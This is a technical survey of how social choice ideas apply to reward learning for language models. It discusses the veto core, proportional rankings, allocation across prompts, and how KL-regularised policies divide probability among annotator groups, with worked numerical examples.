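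A narrowly misses the core, because its opponents make up 35 per cent of the annotators and vetoing it takes just over a third. If the opponents stay evenly split between their two rankings, the Borda rule and the core disagree whenever opponents make up between a third and 40 per cent of the annotators. The disagreement can be much larger with more responses. Suppose there are 100 responses, 51 per cent of annotators rank A first, 49 per cent rank it last, and the other 99 responses have the same average rank. A has the highest Borda score, although the annotators who rank it last have enough votes to veto 48 responses.

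More training on the usual data would not solve this. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The core is B alone. Suppose instead that half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The core is then A alone. In both populations, annotators split evenly on every pair, so a method that uses only pairwise shares must choose a response outside the core in at least one of them. To guarantee a core response, developers would need to have several annotators rank the same responses, as Conitzer and colleagues propose for other reasons, and keep each full ranking.

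This protection disadvantages the majority. In the example, 130 of the 200 annotators lose their first choice. Ianovski and Kondratev discuss a similar case where 60 people rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a, so the core contains only b. They see a good case for a if the options are presidents, since 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge b. If the options are meeting times, most people could attend b, while a would leave the hall half empty. An answer that a chatbot gives to everyone seems closer to the meeting, at least on questions of value, because the 35 per cent in the minority have to use it too.

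Veto rules do not remove the incentive to misreport preferences either. Ianovski and Kondratev consider a pessimistic voter, who judges a core by its worst member. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a false ranking that improves this worst outcome for the voter, whenever such a ranking exists.

### What a veto is worth depends on the list

With only two responses and a 60 to 40 split, the larger group has one veto and the smaller group has none, so the core is the majority's choice. A group needs more than $n/m$ members to veto anything, so a minority is protected only if there are enough responses. The core can still be large when there are many responses. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters each pick a ranking at random, the core contains half the candidates on average.

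Adding near-copies of a response can also change the core. Suppose we add to the 200-annotator example a near-copy of A that everyone considers slightly worse than A. With four responses, the 70 opponents of A still have one veto, but they now need two to block A. The 130 supporters of A now have two vetoes, which is enough to block B because they prefer both A and its copy to B. The core therefore changes from B alone to A alone, though nobody has changed their opinion of the original three responses. More generally, the core moves from B to A once responses like A make up more than 35 per cent of the list. Since developers usually sample the list from a language model, how often the model produces each kind of answer determines which responses each group of annotators can veto.

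In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) treat this dependence as a strength. They study how to choose a statement that a divided population could accept. The Habermas machine, an AI system for group deliberation, does this by generating candidate statements and picking one with the Schulze rule, a voting method that ignores exact copies and always elects a Condorcet winner. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the summaries as interchangeable, the Schulze rule treats them as one alternative, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, just over 1 per cent of voters could reject it.

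Someone still has to choose the distribution of statements. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a base model, which may be more politically moderate than a post-trained model, or drawing a random voter and asking a model to write from that voter's perspective. A developer who chose a distribution full of answers like A would give A's supporters more power, even if the veto calculation were fair.

### Searching an unlimited set of statements

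To handle an unlimited set, Chooi and colleagues replace the share of the list with the probability $\mu(S)$ that a random statement from the distribution belongs to the set $S$. They also allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A group $T$ can now block a statement if its members all prefer every statement in $S$ to it and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

Without the tolerance the core can be empty, because there may always be another statement that everyone prefers. With it, the statements in the core have a total probability of at least $\varepsilon$. In the proof, each voter in turn vetoes their least favourite remaining statements, with a total probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/n$, which leaves a probability of $\varepsilon$ after all $n$ voters.

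Their algorithm samples a large number of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite among those left, until only one remains. With probability at least $1-\delta$ this statement is in the $\varepsilon$-core, after a number of samples and questions of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

This number does not depend on the size of the population. The last statement is in the core of the sampled voters and statements, by the same counting argument as for veto tokens. It remains to show that the sample is representative enough. Every sampled statement outside the $\varepsilon$-core has at least one blocking group, and the sample only has to accurately represent that group and the statements it prefers. This avoids having to check every possible group, of which there are far too many.

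No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose two statements split the voters evenly and one is slightly more common in the distribution. Which statement is in the core depends on which is more common, and finding that out takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A similar argument with two nearly evenly split populations gives the same bound for the number of questions to voters. Recognising a core statement is therefore harder than producing one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 30 random statements are enough to include a core statement, while the formula for the algorithm's sample size gives about 10,800. Finding each voter's least favourite through pairwise comparisons would then take about 58 million comparisons, so the procedure is possible in theory but impractical with human annotators at that size.

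Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had the language model gpt-5-mini play 100 different people, writing one statement and ranking all 100 statements as each person. They repeated this ten times for each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then judged its choice against the full 100 of each. They measured the choice by its critical $\varepsilon$, the smallest tolerance at which a statement is in the core. This is 0 for a statement in the core and about 0.017 for A in the 200-annotator example.

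In the trials on abortion, the average critical $\varepsilon$ was 0.0008 for veto by consumption, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.0108 for Schulze, 0.0203 for instant-runoff voting and 0.0865 for plurality. A random statement averaged 0.0609. The five rules ranked in the same order, with an occasional tie, on the other topics and in real election data, and plurality did worse than a random statement on all six topics. These results suggest that severe Borda failures like the one with 100 responses may be rare. But Chooi and colleagues gave the Borda rule 20 complete rankings, and a reward model that learns from scattered single comparisons could do worse.

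They also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement, first for the mixed population and then for conservative voters only. The table shows the average critical $\varepsilon$ on abortion.

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |
| Model saw only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
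| Model saw 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model saw 20 statements and the rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Model saw descriptions of the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |

For conservative voters, the model did worse than a random statement unless it was given descriptions of the voters. A critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.278 means that some group exceeded the support it needed for a veto by 28 per cent of the population. Chooi and colleagues had expected such trouble, since post-training fits models to the general population. The voters were simulated, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people. Still, the model found good common ground only for a population like the one it had apparently been fitted to, while the voting rule worked for both populations.

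### When the reward model cannot score responses freely

So far, the reward function could give each response any score. Ge and colleagues study a more restricted case, linear social choice, in which each response has a list of numerical features $x$ and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = \langle \theta, x\rangle$. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, with their own weights.

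This restriction can make the veto core impossible to meet. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only by increasing or decreasing value. Call the responses A, B and C, in order of value, and suppose half the annotators rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. B is the only response in the core, but no linear reward can put it first. A single reward function is therefore guaranteed to meet the veto core only if the model can score the responses independently.

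A restricted model can also violate unanimity, which requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets a higher reward. Ge and colleagues prove this for linear rewards and convex losses in general, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Their counterexample starts with responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority has weights (1, 1) and ranks them in that order, while the rest have weights (−1, 0) and rank them in reverse. With a 65 to 35 split, the fitted weights are about (0.42, 0). They then add a near-copy of each response and move one copy a tiny step in the direction (−1, 2). Both groups prefer the moved copy to its original, but the fitted reward gives it a lower score. A comparison between near-copies adds almost the same loss whichever way the model ranks them, so the fit depends almost entirely on comparisons between distant responses,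 where the two groups disagree.

The theorem is about pairs of responses, and the reversed pair need not include the top response. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, the pair is at the bottom of the learned order. But the same argument works if the moved copy is next to the highest-scoring response. The model would then choose a response that everyone considers slightly worse than another. That response would also be outside the veto core, since the whole population can block any response that everyone likes less than some alternative.

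*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough, but the number of responses grows with the size of the model. Each model size therefore has its own difficult dataset, and the proofs do not rule out that a larger model would rank the same dataset correctly. The reversed pair is again near the bottom of the learned order. The paper conjectures that deeper networks and transformers can fail in the same way.

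### Repairing unanimity is easier than repairing majority rule

The same paper describes data on which a linear fit does respect unanimity. All directions of difference between two responses must be equally common in the comparisons, and all differences must have the same length; the first condition alone is not enough. If the fitted weights then reversed a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction everyone prefers would lower the loss for every annotator, so they could not have been the best fit. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences. Covering all directions equally is harder and may mean reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

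Even on such ideal data, the fit can violate majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority preferences over all pairs if they form a ranking. But a developer who cares about proportionality may not want this axiom. In the 200-annotator example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, so majority consistency requires A to come first. The veto core excludes A, so no reward function can satisfy both. Unanimity and the veto core, by contrast, never conflict when the model can score responses freely.

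Ge and colleagues' own fix builds the ranking from the top down without using a loss. At each position, it chooses the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can place there without violating unanimity. This satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, and it would also put A first. Replacing each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the reward restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only majority choices can guarantee unanimity.

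Nasipuri and colleagues instead add an adjustment to each response's linear reward and use linear programming to find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and, as far as cycles allow, the majority preferences. This works on any dataset, but the adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, so the model scores a new response with its linear part alone. They therefore also add a penalty to the program for every comparison the linear part gets wrong.

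They tested this on people's rankings of statements from the Habermas machine, using 500 questions, each with four statements and five voters. The linear part alone reversed 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24 per cent for a linear Bradley-Terry fit. It reversed 1.72 per cent of the remaining majority preferences, compared with 22.71 per cent for the Bradley-Terry fit. The programs had already used these comparisons as constraints, so the figures do not show how well either method ranks new statements. They do suggest that reversals of unanimous preferences are fairly uncommon in practice. Most of the improvement comes from following majorities more closely, which does not help a minority exercise its veto.

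### Richer representations reveal more cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses another consequence of greater flexibility. A reward model scores an internal representation of each response, so two responses with the same representation get the same reward. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. To match these figures, each response's reward would have to exceed the next one's by $\log 2$ around the cycle. The three gaps would add up to $3\log 2$, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. A representation that does not distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$ hides the cycle, but the reward model then treats the two-to-one preference between them as a tie.

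Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. The embedding loss comes from distinctions missing from the representation, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that are represented but that no single reward can fit. They prove that a finer representation lowers their bound on the embedding loss and raises their bound on the agreement cost. In experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

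A finer representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can reproduce any reward function the coarser one allows, so switching to it cannot raise the lowest achievable loss unless there are other restrictions on the reward. Where the measured total did rise, the cause must be something other than the added distinctions, perhaps such restrictions, incomplete training, or representations that did not preserve every earlier distinction.

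A reward function also cannot fit every comparison in a cycle, but it can still put a core response first. The two-to-one cycle arises, for example, when equal thirds of the annotators rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, then $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and then $y_3, y_1, y_2$. A third of the annotators is just too few for a veto. Two thirds have one veto, but no two groups rank the same response last. All three responses are therefore in the core, and a reward function can put any of them first and meet the guarantee, even though two thirds of the annotators would prefer a different one.

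## Sharing influence within one reward function, across ranks and prompts

A reward function ranks all the responses to every prompt, and choosing the top response uses only a small part of that information. A group whose preferred response is not ranked first could therefore receive its share of influence lower in the ranking or on other prompts.

### Proportional rankings

Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Rankings*, ask for a ranking in which every initial segment represents cohesive groups in proportion to their size. The top three responses should represent these groups fairly, and so should the top ten. This is useful when nobody knows how far down the list people will read, as with a recommender system for several types of user.

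Suppose a model has written 20 responses to a question about a disputed law, ten that take a side and ten that survey the arguments. Of 200 annotators, 130 prefer every one-sided response to every survey, and the other 70 prefer every survey to every one-sided response. PSC with the Hare quota, applied to the top k responses for every k, requires at least one survey in the top three and at least three in the top ten. Whether the Borda rule meets these requirements depends on how annotators order responses of the same kind. If they have no common order, annotators on average rank each one-sided response above 11 of the other 19 responses and each survey above 8, so Borda puts all ten one-sided responses first and fails both requirements. If they all order each kind in the same way, the best survey ties for fourth place and the top ten contains three or four surveys, so Borda meets the requirement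 for the top ten but not for the top three.

Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, measures influence by pairs instead of places. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators submits the same ranking of $m$ responses, the collective ranking should agree with theirs on at least

$$\Big\lfloor \alpha\cdot\tfrac{m(m-1)}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

pairs. Most classical rules fail this test. Given two opposite rankings, one with 51 per cent support and one with 49 per cent, they simply return the first, and so does the Borda order that a standard reward function learns.

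Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule puts the Borda winner first and removes it. It then reduces the weight of each input ranking in proportion to how much that ranking contributed to the winner's score, and repeats the process with the remaining responses. In an example with seven candidates, the output should agree with a ranking that holds 10 per cent of the weight on two of the 21 pairs. The Kemeny rule, which maximises total agreement, produces an output that agrees with it on none, while the output of Lederer's rule agrees on four. The rule's proportionality guarantee covers only groups of people who submit identical rankings. A more complex version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, extends it to groups whose rankings differ.

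Agreeing with a minority on its share of pairs does not guarantee it any influence over the top of the ranking. Suppose 65 per cent of annotators rank ten responses from 1 to 10 and 35 per cent rank them in reverse. There are 45 pairs, so a proportional ranking should agree with the minority on at least 15. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 agrees with it on exactly 15, but all of them are among the bottom six places, and the top four are the same as in the majority's ranking.

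### Imperfect agreement, and vetoes over high places

PSC does protect the top places, but a group loses its claim if even one member ranks one outside response too high. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, reduce the claim instead of cancelling it. Let $D_T(X)$ be the set of responses outside $X$ that some member of group $T$ ranks above a member of $X$. For every top segment $W$ of size $k$ and every group with $|T| > \ell\cdot n/(k+1)$, their robust PSC requires

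$$|X\cap W| \ge \min\big(|X|,\; \ell - |D_T(X)|\big).$$

The group therefore loses at most one place for each outside response that disrupts the agreement. They show that any smaller deduction would be impossible in some cases.

In the 200-annotator example, A must come first because a majority of 130 annotators rank it first. Ordinary PSC still allows the order A, C, B, although 165 annotators prefer B to C. Those 165 make up two quotas when the top two places are filled, but they are not a solid coalition for B because 130 of them rank A above it. Robust PSC counts A as one of their two places and still owes them the other, so the order must be A, B, C.

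Micha and Kizilkaya also extend the proportional veto core from the top response to the whole ranking. Every response has to appear somewhere, so a group can only limit how high it appears. Count a response together with every response that at least one member of $T$ ranks below it. The group can keep the response out of place $r$ if this count is less than

$$\frac{|T|}{n}\,(m-r+1).$$

In the example, the 70 annotators who rank A last can keep it out of first place, since 1 is less than 1.05, but not out of second, where the threshold is 0.7. The 130 who rank C last can keep it out of both places, so the only order left is B, A, C.

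Objecting to responses one at a time is not always enough. In an example with five voters and four candidates, two voters rank b and d below the other two but disagree about which is worse. They can't keep b out of first place or d out of second, because b and d each count towards the other's total. A stronger, setwise version of the veto lets them object to the pair together, which stops b and d from taking the top two places.

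A ranking satisfies this setwise veto exactly when its reverse satisfies robust PSC for annotators with reversed preferences, because keeping a set of responses away from the top of a ranking means moving it up the reversed ranking. An algorithm for either guarantee can therefore provide the other if its input and output rankings are reversed. But one ranking cannot always satisfy both for the same annotators. In the 200-annotator example, robust PSC requires A to be first and the veto requires B to be first. A developer still has to decide whether a group's size entitles it to promote responses or to hold them back.

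Several familiar rules do not always meet these standards. Ranking responses in reverse order of elimination under veto by consumption satisfies the one-at-a-time veto but can fail the setwise version. The expanding approvals rule can fail robust PSC no matter how it breaks ties and divides payments. Building the ranking from the bottom does meet the standards. The single transferable vote selects $m-1$ of the $m$ responses, and the one left over is ranked last. The rule then runs again on the selected responses. In the example, it first selects A and B, which puts C last, and then selects A. One of Phragmén's methods can replace the single transferable vote, and both versions run in polynomial time.

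Some guarantees based on approvals still conflict with PSC. Suppose four annotators each have a different favourite but all rank x second. PSC gives the top four places to the four favourites, so x comes fifth. But if each annotator approves their top two and x is missing from the top two places, two annotators have no approved response there. They are half the group and both approve x, so these guarantees forbid that outcome. Micha and Kizilkaya reconcile the two approaches only for a committee of fixed size. They modify the expanding approvals rule so that annotators may spend their budgets on a response only if every coalition with an unmet claim under robust PSC keeps enough to cover it. The committee then satisfies both robust PSC and an approval-based axiom at every cut-off, but the running time grows exponentially with the committee's size.

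### When people see more than the top response

The lower places in a ranking matter only when people see several responses, such as drafts to choose from or comments under a news article. Even then, a reward function may not be enough on its own, because it scores each response separately. A reward model is likely to give near-copies almost the same score, so ten similar surveys would appear next to each other in the ranking. Mixing them in with other responses requires a further step that considers the whole list.

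Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, add such a step to the ranking of public comments. They look for the set of $k$ comments with the highest total score among those that satisfy JR. Their data come from two sessions on Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions and vote on each other's answers. Each session had about 300 participants, and the ten questions concerned campus protests and the right to assemble. Revel and colleagues selected eight comments per question, so any group of about 38 people who approved the same comment had a claim under JR.

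They scored comments in three ways: by the number of approvals, which they call engagement; by the lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants; and by a text classifier for qualities such as respect and reasoning. The last column of the table shows the score of the best eight comments divided by the score of the eight chosen under JR.

| Score | Questions where the top eight already met JR | Participants with no approved comment | The same after requiring JR | Average score ratio |
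|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval across political groups | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Requiring JR therefore reduced engagement by about 5 per cent. In theory the ratio can be much higher, up to 8 for the lowest-approval score. The ratio was low here because the algorithm never needed more than two comments to give every large cohesive group a representative, and could then choose the other six or more by score alone. For the classifier, the figure of 1.18 overstates the loss due to JR, because its top eight comments already met JR on every question. The approximate algorithm replaced some of them anyway, which caused the extra loss.

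Participants voted on only a few comments each, so most of the approvals are predictions by Remesh's model. Revel and colleagues also reordered old comments without showing the new lists to anyone. Their guarantee covers the top eight as a whole, so someone who reads only the first two or three comments may see only one point of view.

### Treating each prompt as a seat

A group can also receive its share across prompts. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voters who make $T$ decisions, choosing one alternative each time. In reward learning each prompt is a decision, and the response with the highest reward wins. A group agrees on a prompt if all its members approve some response to it. Suppose a group $S$ agrees on $k$ prompts and

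$$|S| \ge \ell\cdot\frac{n}{k}.$$

Strong PJR requires at least $\ell$ prompts on which some member of the group approves the winner. Strong EJR requires one particular member to approve the winner on at least $\ell$ prompts. Under either axiom, a group of 35 per cent that agrees on only 500 of 1,000 prompts has a claim to 175 prompts, half the 350 it could claim if it agreed on all 1,000. *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (AIhub, 2024), a summary by the same researchers, uses these names. The current version of their paper drops the word "strong" and calls an axiom weak if it protects only groups that agree every time.

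In Peters's emoji example, ten annotators judge responses to ten prompts. On every prompt, six approve only the response without emojis and four approve only the response with them. Strong PJR requires choosing the majority's preferred response on six prompts and the minority's on four. Three rules produce this split in different ways.

Sequential Phragmén gives the supporters of each winning response one unit of load to share. It picks the response whose supporters would end up with the lowest load each. A win adds 1/6 to the load of each majority member, or 1/4 to the load of each minority member. The majority wins the first prompt because 1/6 is less than 1/4, and the minority wins the second because 1/4 is less than 2/6. Under equal shares, each annotator has a budget of 1 and each prompt costs 1. A win costs each majority member less, so the majority buys the first six prompts and runs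 out of money. PAV compares all sequences of winners, and its score is highest for any sequence in which the majority wins six prompts and the minority wins four.

| Rule | Prompts the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Majority or Borda on each prompt | None |
| Sequential Phragmén, with ties going to the majority | 2, 5, 7 and 10 |
| Equal shares | 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| PAV | Any four |

A single deterministic reward function can produce any of these results. The prompt is one of its inputs, so it can reward the response with emojis more on four prompts and less on the other six. The model then answers each prompt the same way every time.

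The rules differ more when a group agrees on only some prompts. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always agree with each other, while the other 30 agree on the first seven of ten prompts and then each want something different. The 30 have a claim to two prompts. Under equal shares, the 70 buy the first seven and run out of money. None of the 30 can afford any of the last three alone, so the rule stops, and the usual ways of filling those prompts give them to the 70 as well. Equal shares still satisfies weak EJR, and it satisfies strong PJR whenever it decides every prompt without stopping early, because the annotators then spend their whole budgets on responses they approve.

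Sequential Phragmén satisfies strong PJR without knowing any future preferences, but it can fail even weak EJR. PAV satisfies strong EJR but needs all the preferences in advance. This is a serious drawback for a department that hires one person a year, but much less so for reward learning, where developers usually collect a dataset before training on it. A polynomial-time local search also satisfies strong EJR. In data from US general elections in California and Colorado, covering federal, state and local offices and ballot initiatives, PAV spread approved outcomes more evenly among voters than choosing the most popular option on each issue, with almost no loss in average approval.

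Annotators usually rank responses instead of approving them, which limits what any rule can guarantee. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) treats each annotator's top $r$ responses as approved and requires the axioms to hold for every $r$. No rule can then guarantee EJR. Suppose one annotator always ranks a, b, c and the other always ranks c, b, a. With $r = 1$, each has a claim to half the prompts, so a and c must both win at least once. With $r = 2$, both approve b every time, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve every winner. This is impossible because the winners include a and c, and neither annotator approves both. A rule can still guarantee strong PJR if the cut-off is the same for all annotators and prompts, although the paper's algorithm takes exponential time.

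If each annotator can have a different cut-off on each prompt, no rule can guarantee even the weak form of JR. In the worst case, no rule comes closer to PJR than serial dictatorship, in which annotators take turns choosing their favourite response. With 200 annotators and 1,000 prompts, each annotator chooses five times, so PJR holds exactly. With only ten prompts, a group can fall nine prompts short of its claim. Taking turns also ignores compromises. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, a similar rule had the lowest average approval of the rules they tested.

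### Why standard training gives the majority every prompt

The usual training loss is a sum over prompts. If every response to every prompt can have its own reward, minimising the sum means minimising each prompt's term separately. Each prompt then gets its own Borda order, which is the majority's order when there are two responses, so a group that loses on some prompts gets no extra influence on the others.

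A method that considered all prompts together would still need to know who made each judgment. Suppose ten annotators split six to four on every prompt, but the four change from prompt to prompt so that each annotator is in the minority on four prompts out of every ten. Majority rule then satisfies each annotator on the other six, and there is no permanent minority to compensate. The share of annotators on each side of each prompt is the same as in the emoji example, so the two cases look identical in pooled data.

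Chandak and colleagues observed this majority bias in a trained model. Using data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, they trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and a combined model on 100 answers from each country. They then generated 100 decisions, each with 100 alternatives chosen to cause disagreement, and counted each country's model as one vote for its top-ranked alternative. The combined model chose the alternative with the most votes in 84 per cent of the decisions. Proportional rules gave much more equal results across countries. Training on the same number of answers from every country therefore did not make the combined model proportional. Ordinary prompts may cause less disagreement, which would make the choice of rule matter less.

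Developers could record annotators' identities and use a proportional rule to choose a target response for each prompt, but training could still undo the proportional split. If the reward model cannot distinguish the four emoji prompts from the other six, it learns only that the response with emojis wins 40 per cent of the time. The fitted reward is then about 0.41 higher for the response without emojis, so that response wins on every new prompt. The six to four split would survive only if the reward model memorised individual prompts or the minority's four prompts had something in common, such as a casual tone.

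*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that apply one scoring rule repeatedly and methods that track past rounds to balance representation. A trained reward function does not track past rounds, so developers would have to build the balance into its training data.

### Winning only the prompts that matter least

Strong PJR and strong EJR measure a group's share by the number of prompts it wins, so a group could receive its full share on prompts it hardly cares about. Suppose the 40 per cent minority values winning two of the ten prompts at 10 points each and the other eight at 1 point each, for a total of 28. Winning four of the ordinary prompts satisfies strong PJR but gives the minority only 4 points, or 14 per cent of the total. Winning both important prompts and two ordinary ones would give it 22 points, or 79 per cent. If the majority values all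 ten prompts equally, it does equally well under both allocations.

None of the rules searches for such an allocation. Equal shares would give the minority the last four prompts whatever they were about. If the four were chosen at random before training, the minority would get 40 per cent of the points on average, but it would lose both important prompts a third of the time. Counting prompts also gives power to the people who write them. If someone added ten trivial prompts to the dataset, the minority's claim would rise to eight prompts, and it could win all eight without winning either prompt it cares about.

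Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some issues may be more critical to certain minority groups, and suggest weighting issues by importance or letting voters report utilities. Ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly an annotator feels, so a mild preference about emojis looks the same as a strong one about religion. Developers could ask annotators how much each prompt matters, but annotators would have a reason to exaggerate. Giving everyone the same number of points to spread over the prompts would limit this, though annotators could still understate how much they cared about prompts where they expected to get their way, and save those points for others.

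Developers could also apply the axioms to each topic separately, which would guarantee the minority 40 per cent of the prompts on the topic it cares about most. But this would rule out mutually beneficial trades between topics. It also works only if each topic has enough prompts, since 40 per cent of two prompts rounds down to zero.

The objection is weak for a preference like the one about emojis, which probably matters about equally on every prompt. It is much more serious for political and religious questions, where a group may care more about a few prompts than about all the others combined. The number of prompts a group wins is then a poor measure of its influence.

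## When a single reward function yields a mixed policy

A reward function can divide ranks and prompts among groups even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Dividing probability among them requires a mixed policy, which gives several responses to the same prompt a nonzero probability. A common claim is that a single reward function cannot serve several groups. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility theorem for aligning a model with diverse preferences through a single reward.

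No single ranking can match conflicting rankings, but a policy could still give each group's favourite a fair probability. Whether one reward function can produce such a policy is a separate question.

### Plain maximisation picks one response

Suppose training maximises the expected value of a single reward function and nothing else. For one prompt, the expected reward is the weighted average $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so it is always optimal to put all the probability on a response with the highest reward. A finite sequence of choices, such as the words of an answer, also always has a deterministic optimal policy, which can be found by working backwards from the last step and picking a best choice at each step given the choices that follow.

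*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two responses and two nearly equal groups, the response preferred by the slightly larger group gets a probability of 1, and a tiny shift in the population can reverse the outcome. If two responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal, so the reward does not determine their shares. Plain maximisation therefore cannot guarantee any axiom that only mixed policies meet.

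### A penalty makes almost any mixture possible

With the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, so it gives some probability to every response the base model can produce.

The formula also works in reverse. Take any target policy that gives a positive probability to every response the base model can produce, and to no others, and set

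$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Then $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\beta r} = \pi_{\text{target}}$, so the target is the optimal policy. One reward function can encode any proportional policy a developer considers fair. If the target gives some responses no probability, giving those responses very low rewards can bring the optimal policy as close to the target as the developer likes.

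In the 200-annotator example, suppose the target is each response's share of first choices: 0.65 for A and 0.175 each for B and C. Suppose the base model takes a side (A) 20 per cent of the time, surveys the arguments (B) 50 per cent and refuses (C) 30 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards that produce the target are about 1.18 for A, −1.05 for B and −0.54 for C. B has a lower reward than C, although 82.5 per cent of annotators prefer B to C, because the base model produces B far more often than the target requires.

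These rewards no longer measure how much people like a response, and a developer who used them to rank drafts would put the refusal above the survey. They also work for only one penalty strength. If the developer doubled $\beta$ without recalculating the rewards, A's probability would rise from 0.65 to 0.93.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise the rewards of good responses that the base model rarely produces, so that the optimal policy gives all good responses the same probability, regardless of how many people favour each one. This made the outputs of language models and molecule-generating models more diverse without lowering their quality. The same adjustment could instead make each response's probability match the share of people who favour it.

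So the obstacle is how developers fit and use the reward, not that it is a single number. The standard pipeline fits rewards to pooled comparisons rather than starting from a target policy, and those comparisons may not contain the information a developer needs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the annotators' average reward from such data, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons. Suppose one response wins 75 per cent of the time. Both annotators might favour it by a reward gap of about 1.1, or one might be almost indifferent while the other favours it by a very large gap. Both cases produce the same data but very different average gaps, so fitting more reward functions to that data would not help.

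### What the standard fit produces

With two responses, the standard fit can be exactly proportional. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry fit sets $r(y_1)-r(y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With a uniform base and $\beta = 1$,

$$\pi(y_1) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) = p.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 51 to 49 split among annotators becomes a 51 to 49 split in the model's answers. The model's split is about 60 to 40 with $\beta = 10$ and about 98 to 2 with $\beta = 100$.

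With three responses, the match usually fails even at $\beta = 1$. The fitted rewards in the 200-annotator example are about 1.125 for A, 0.945 for B and 0 for C. A uniform base then gives these policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Policy with β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Policy with β = 3.6 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Policy with β = 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00001 |
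| Policy with β = 1,000 | 1.00 | less than 10⁻⁷⁸ | practically 0 |

No value of $\beta$ makes the policy match the first-choice shares. B and C have equal numbers of first choices, but B has the higher fitted reward, so B gets more probability whenever $\beta$ is positive. The other population of 200 has the same pairwise shares, so its fitted rewards are identical, but the policy with $\beta = 1$ is fairly close to its first-choice shares of 0.475, 0.35 and 0.175.

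The last row of the table is realistic. GX-Chen and colleagues use a penalty weight of 0.001, equivalent to $\beta = 1{,}000$, as an example of a weak penalty that leaves effectively one solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents such a collapse, because every response keeps a positive probability. But if B's probability is below $10^{-78}$, the policy will in practice never produce it, so the people who prefer B get no benefit.

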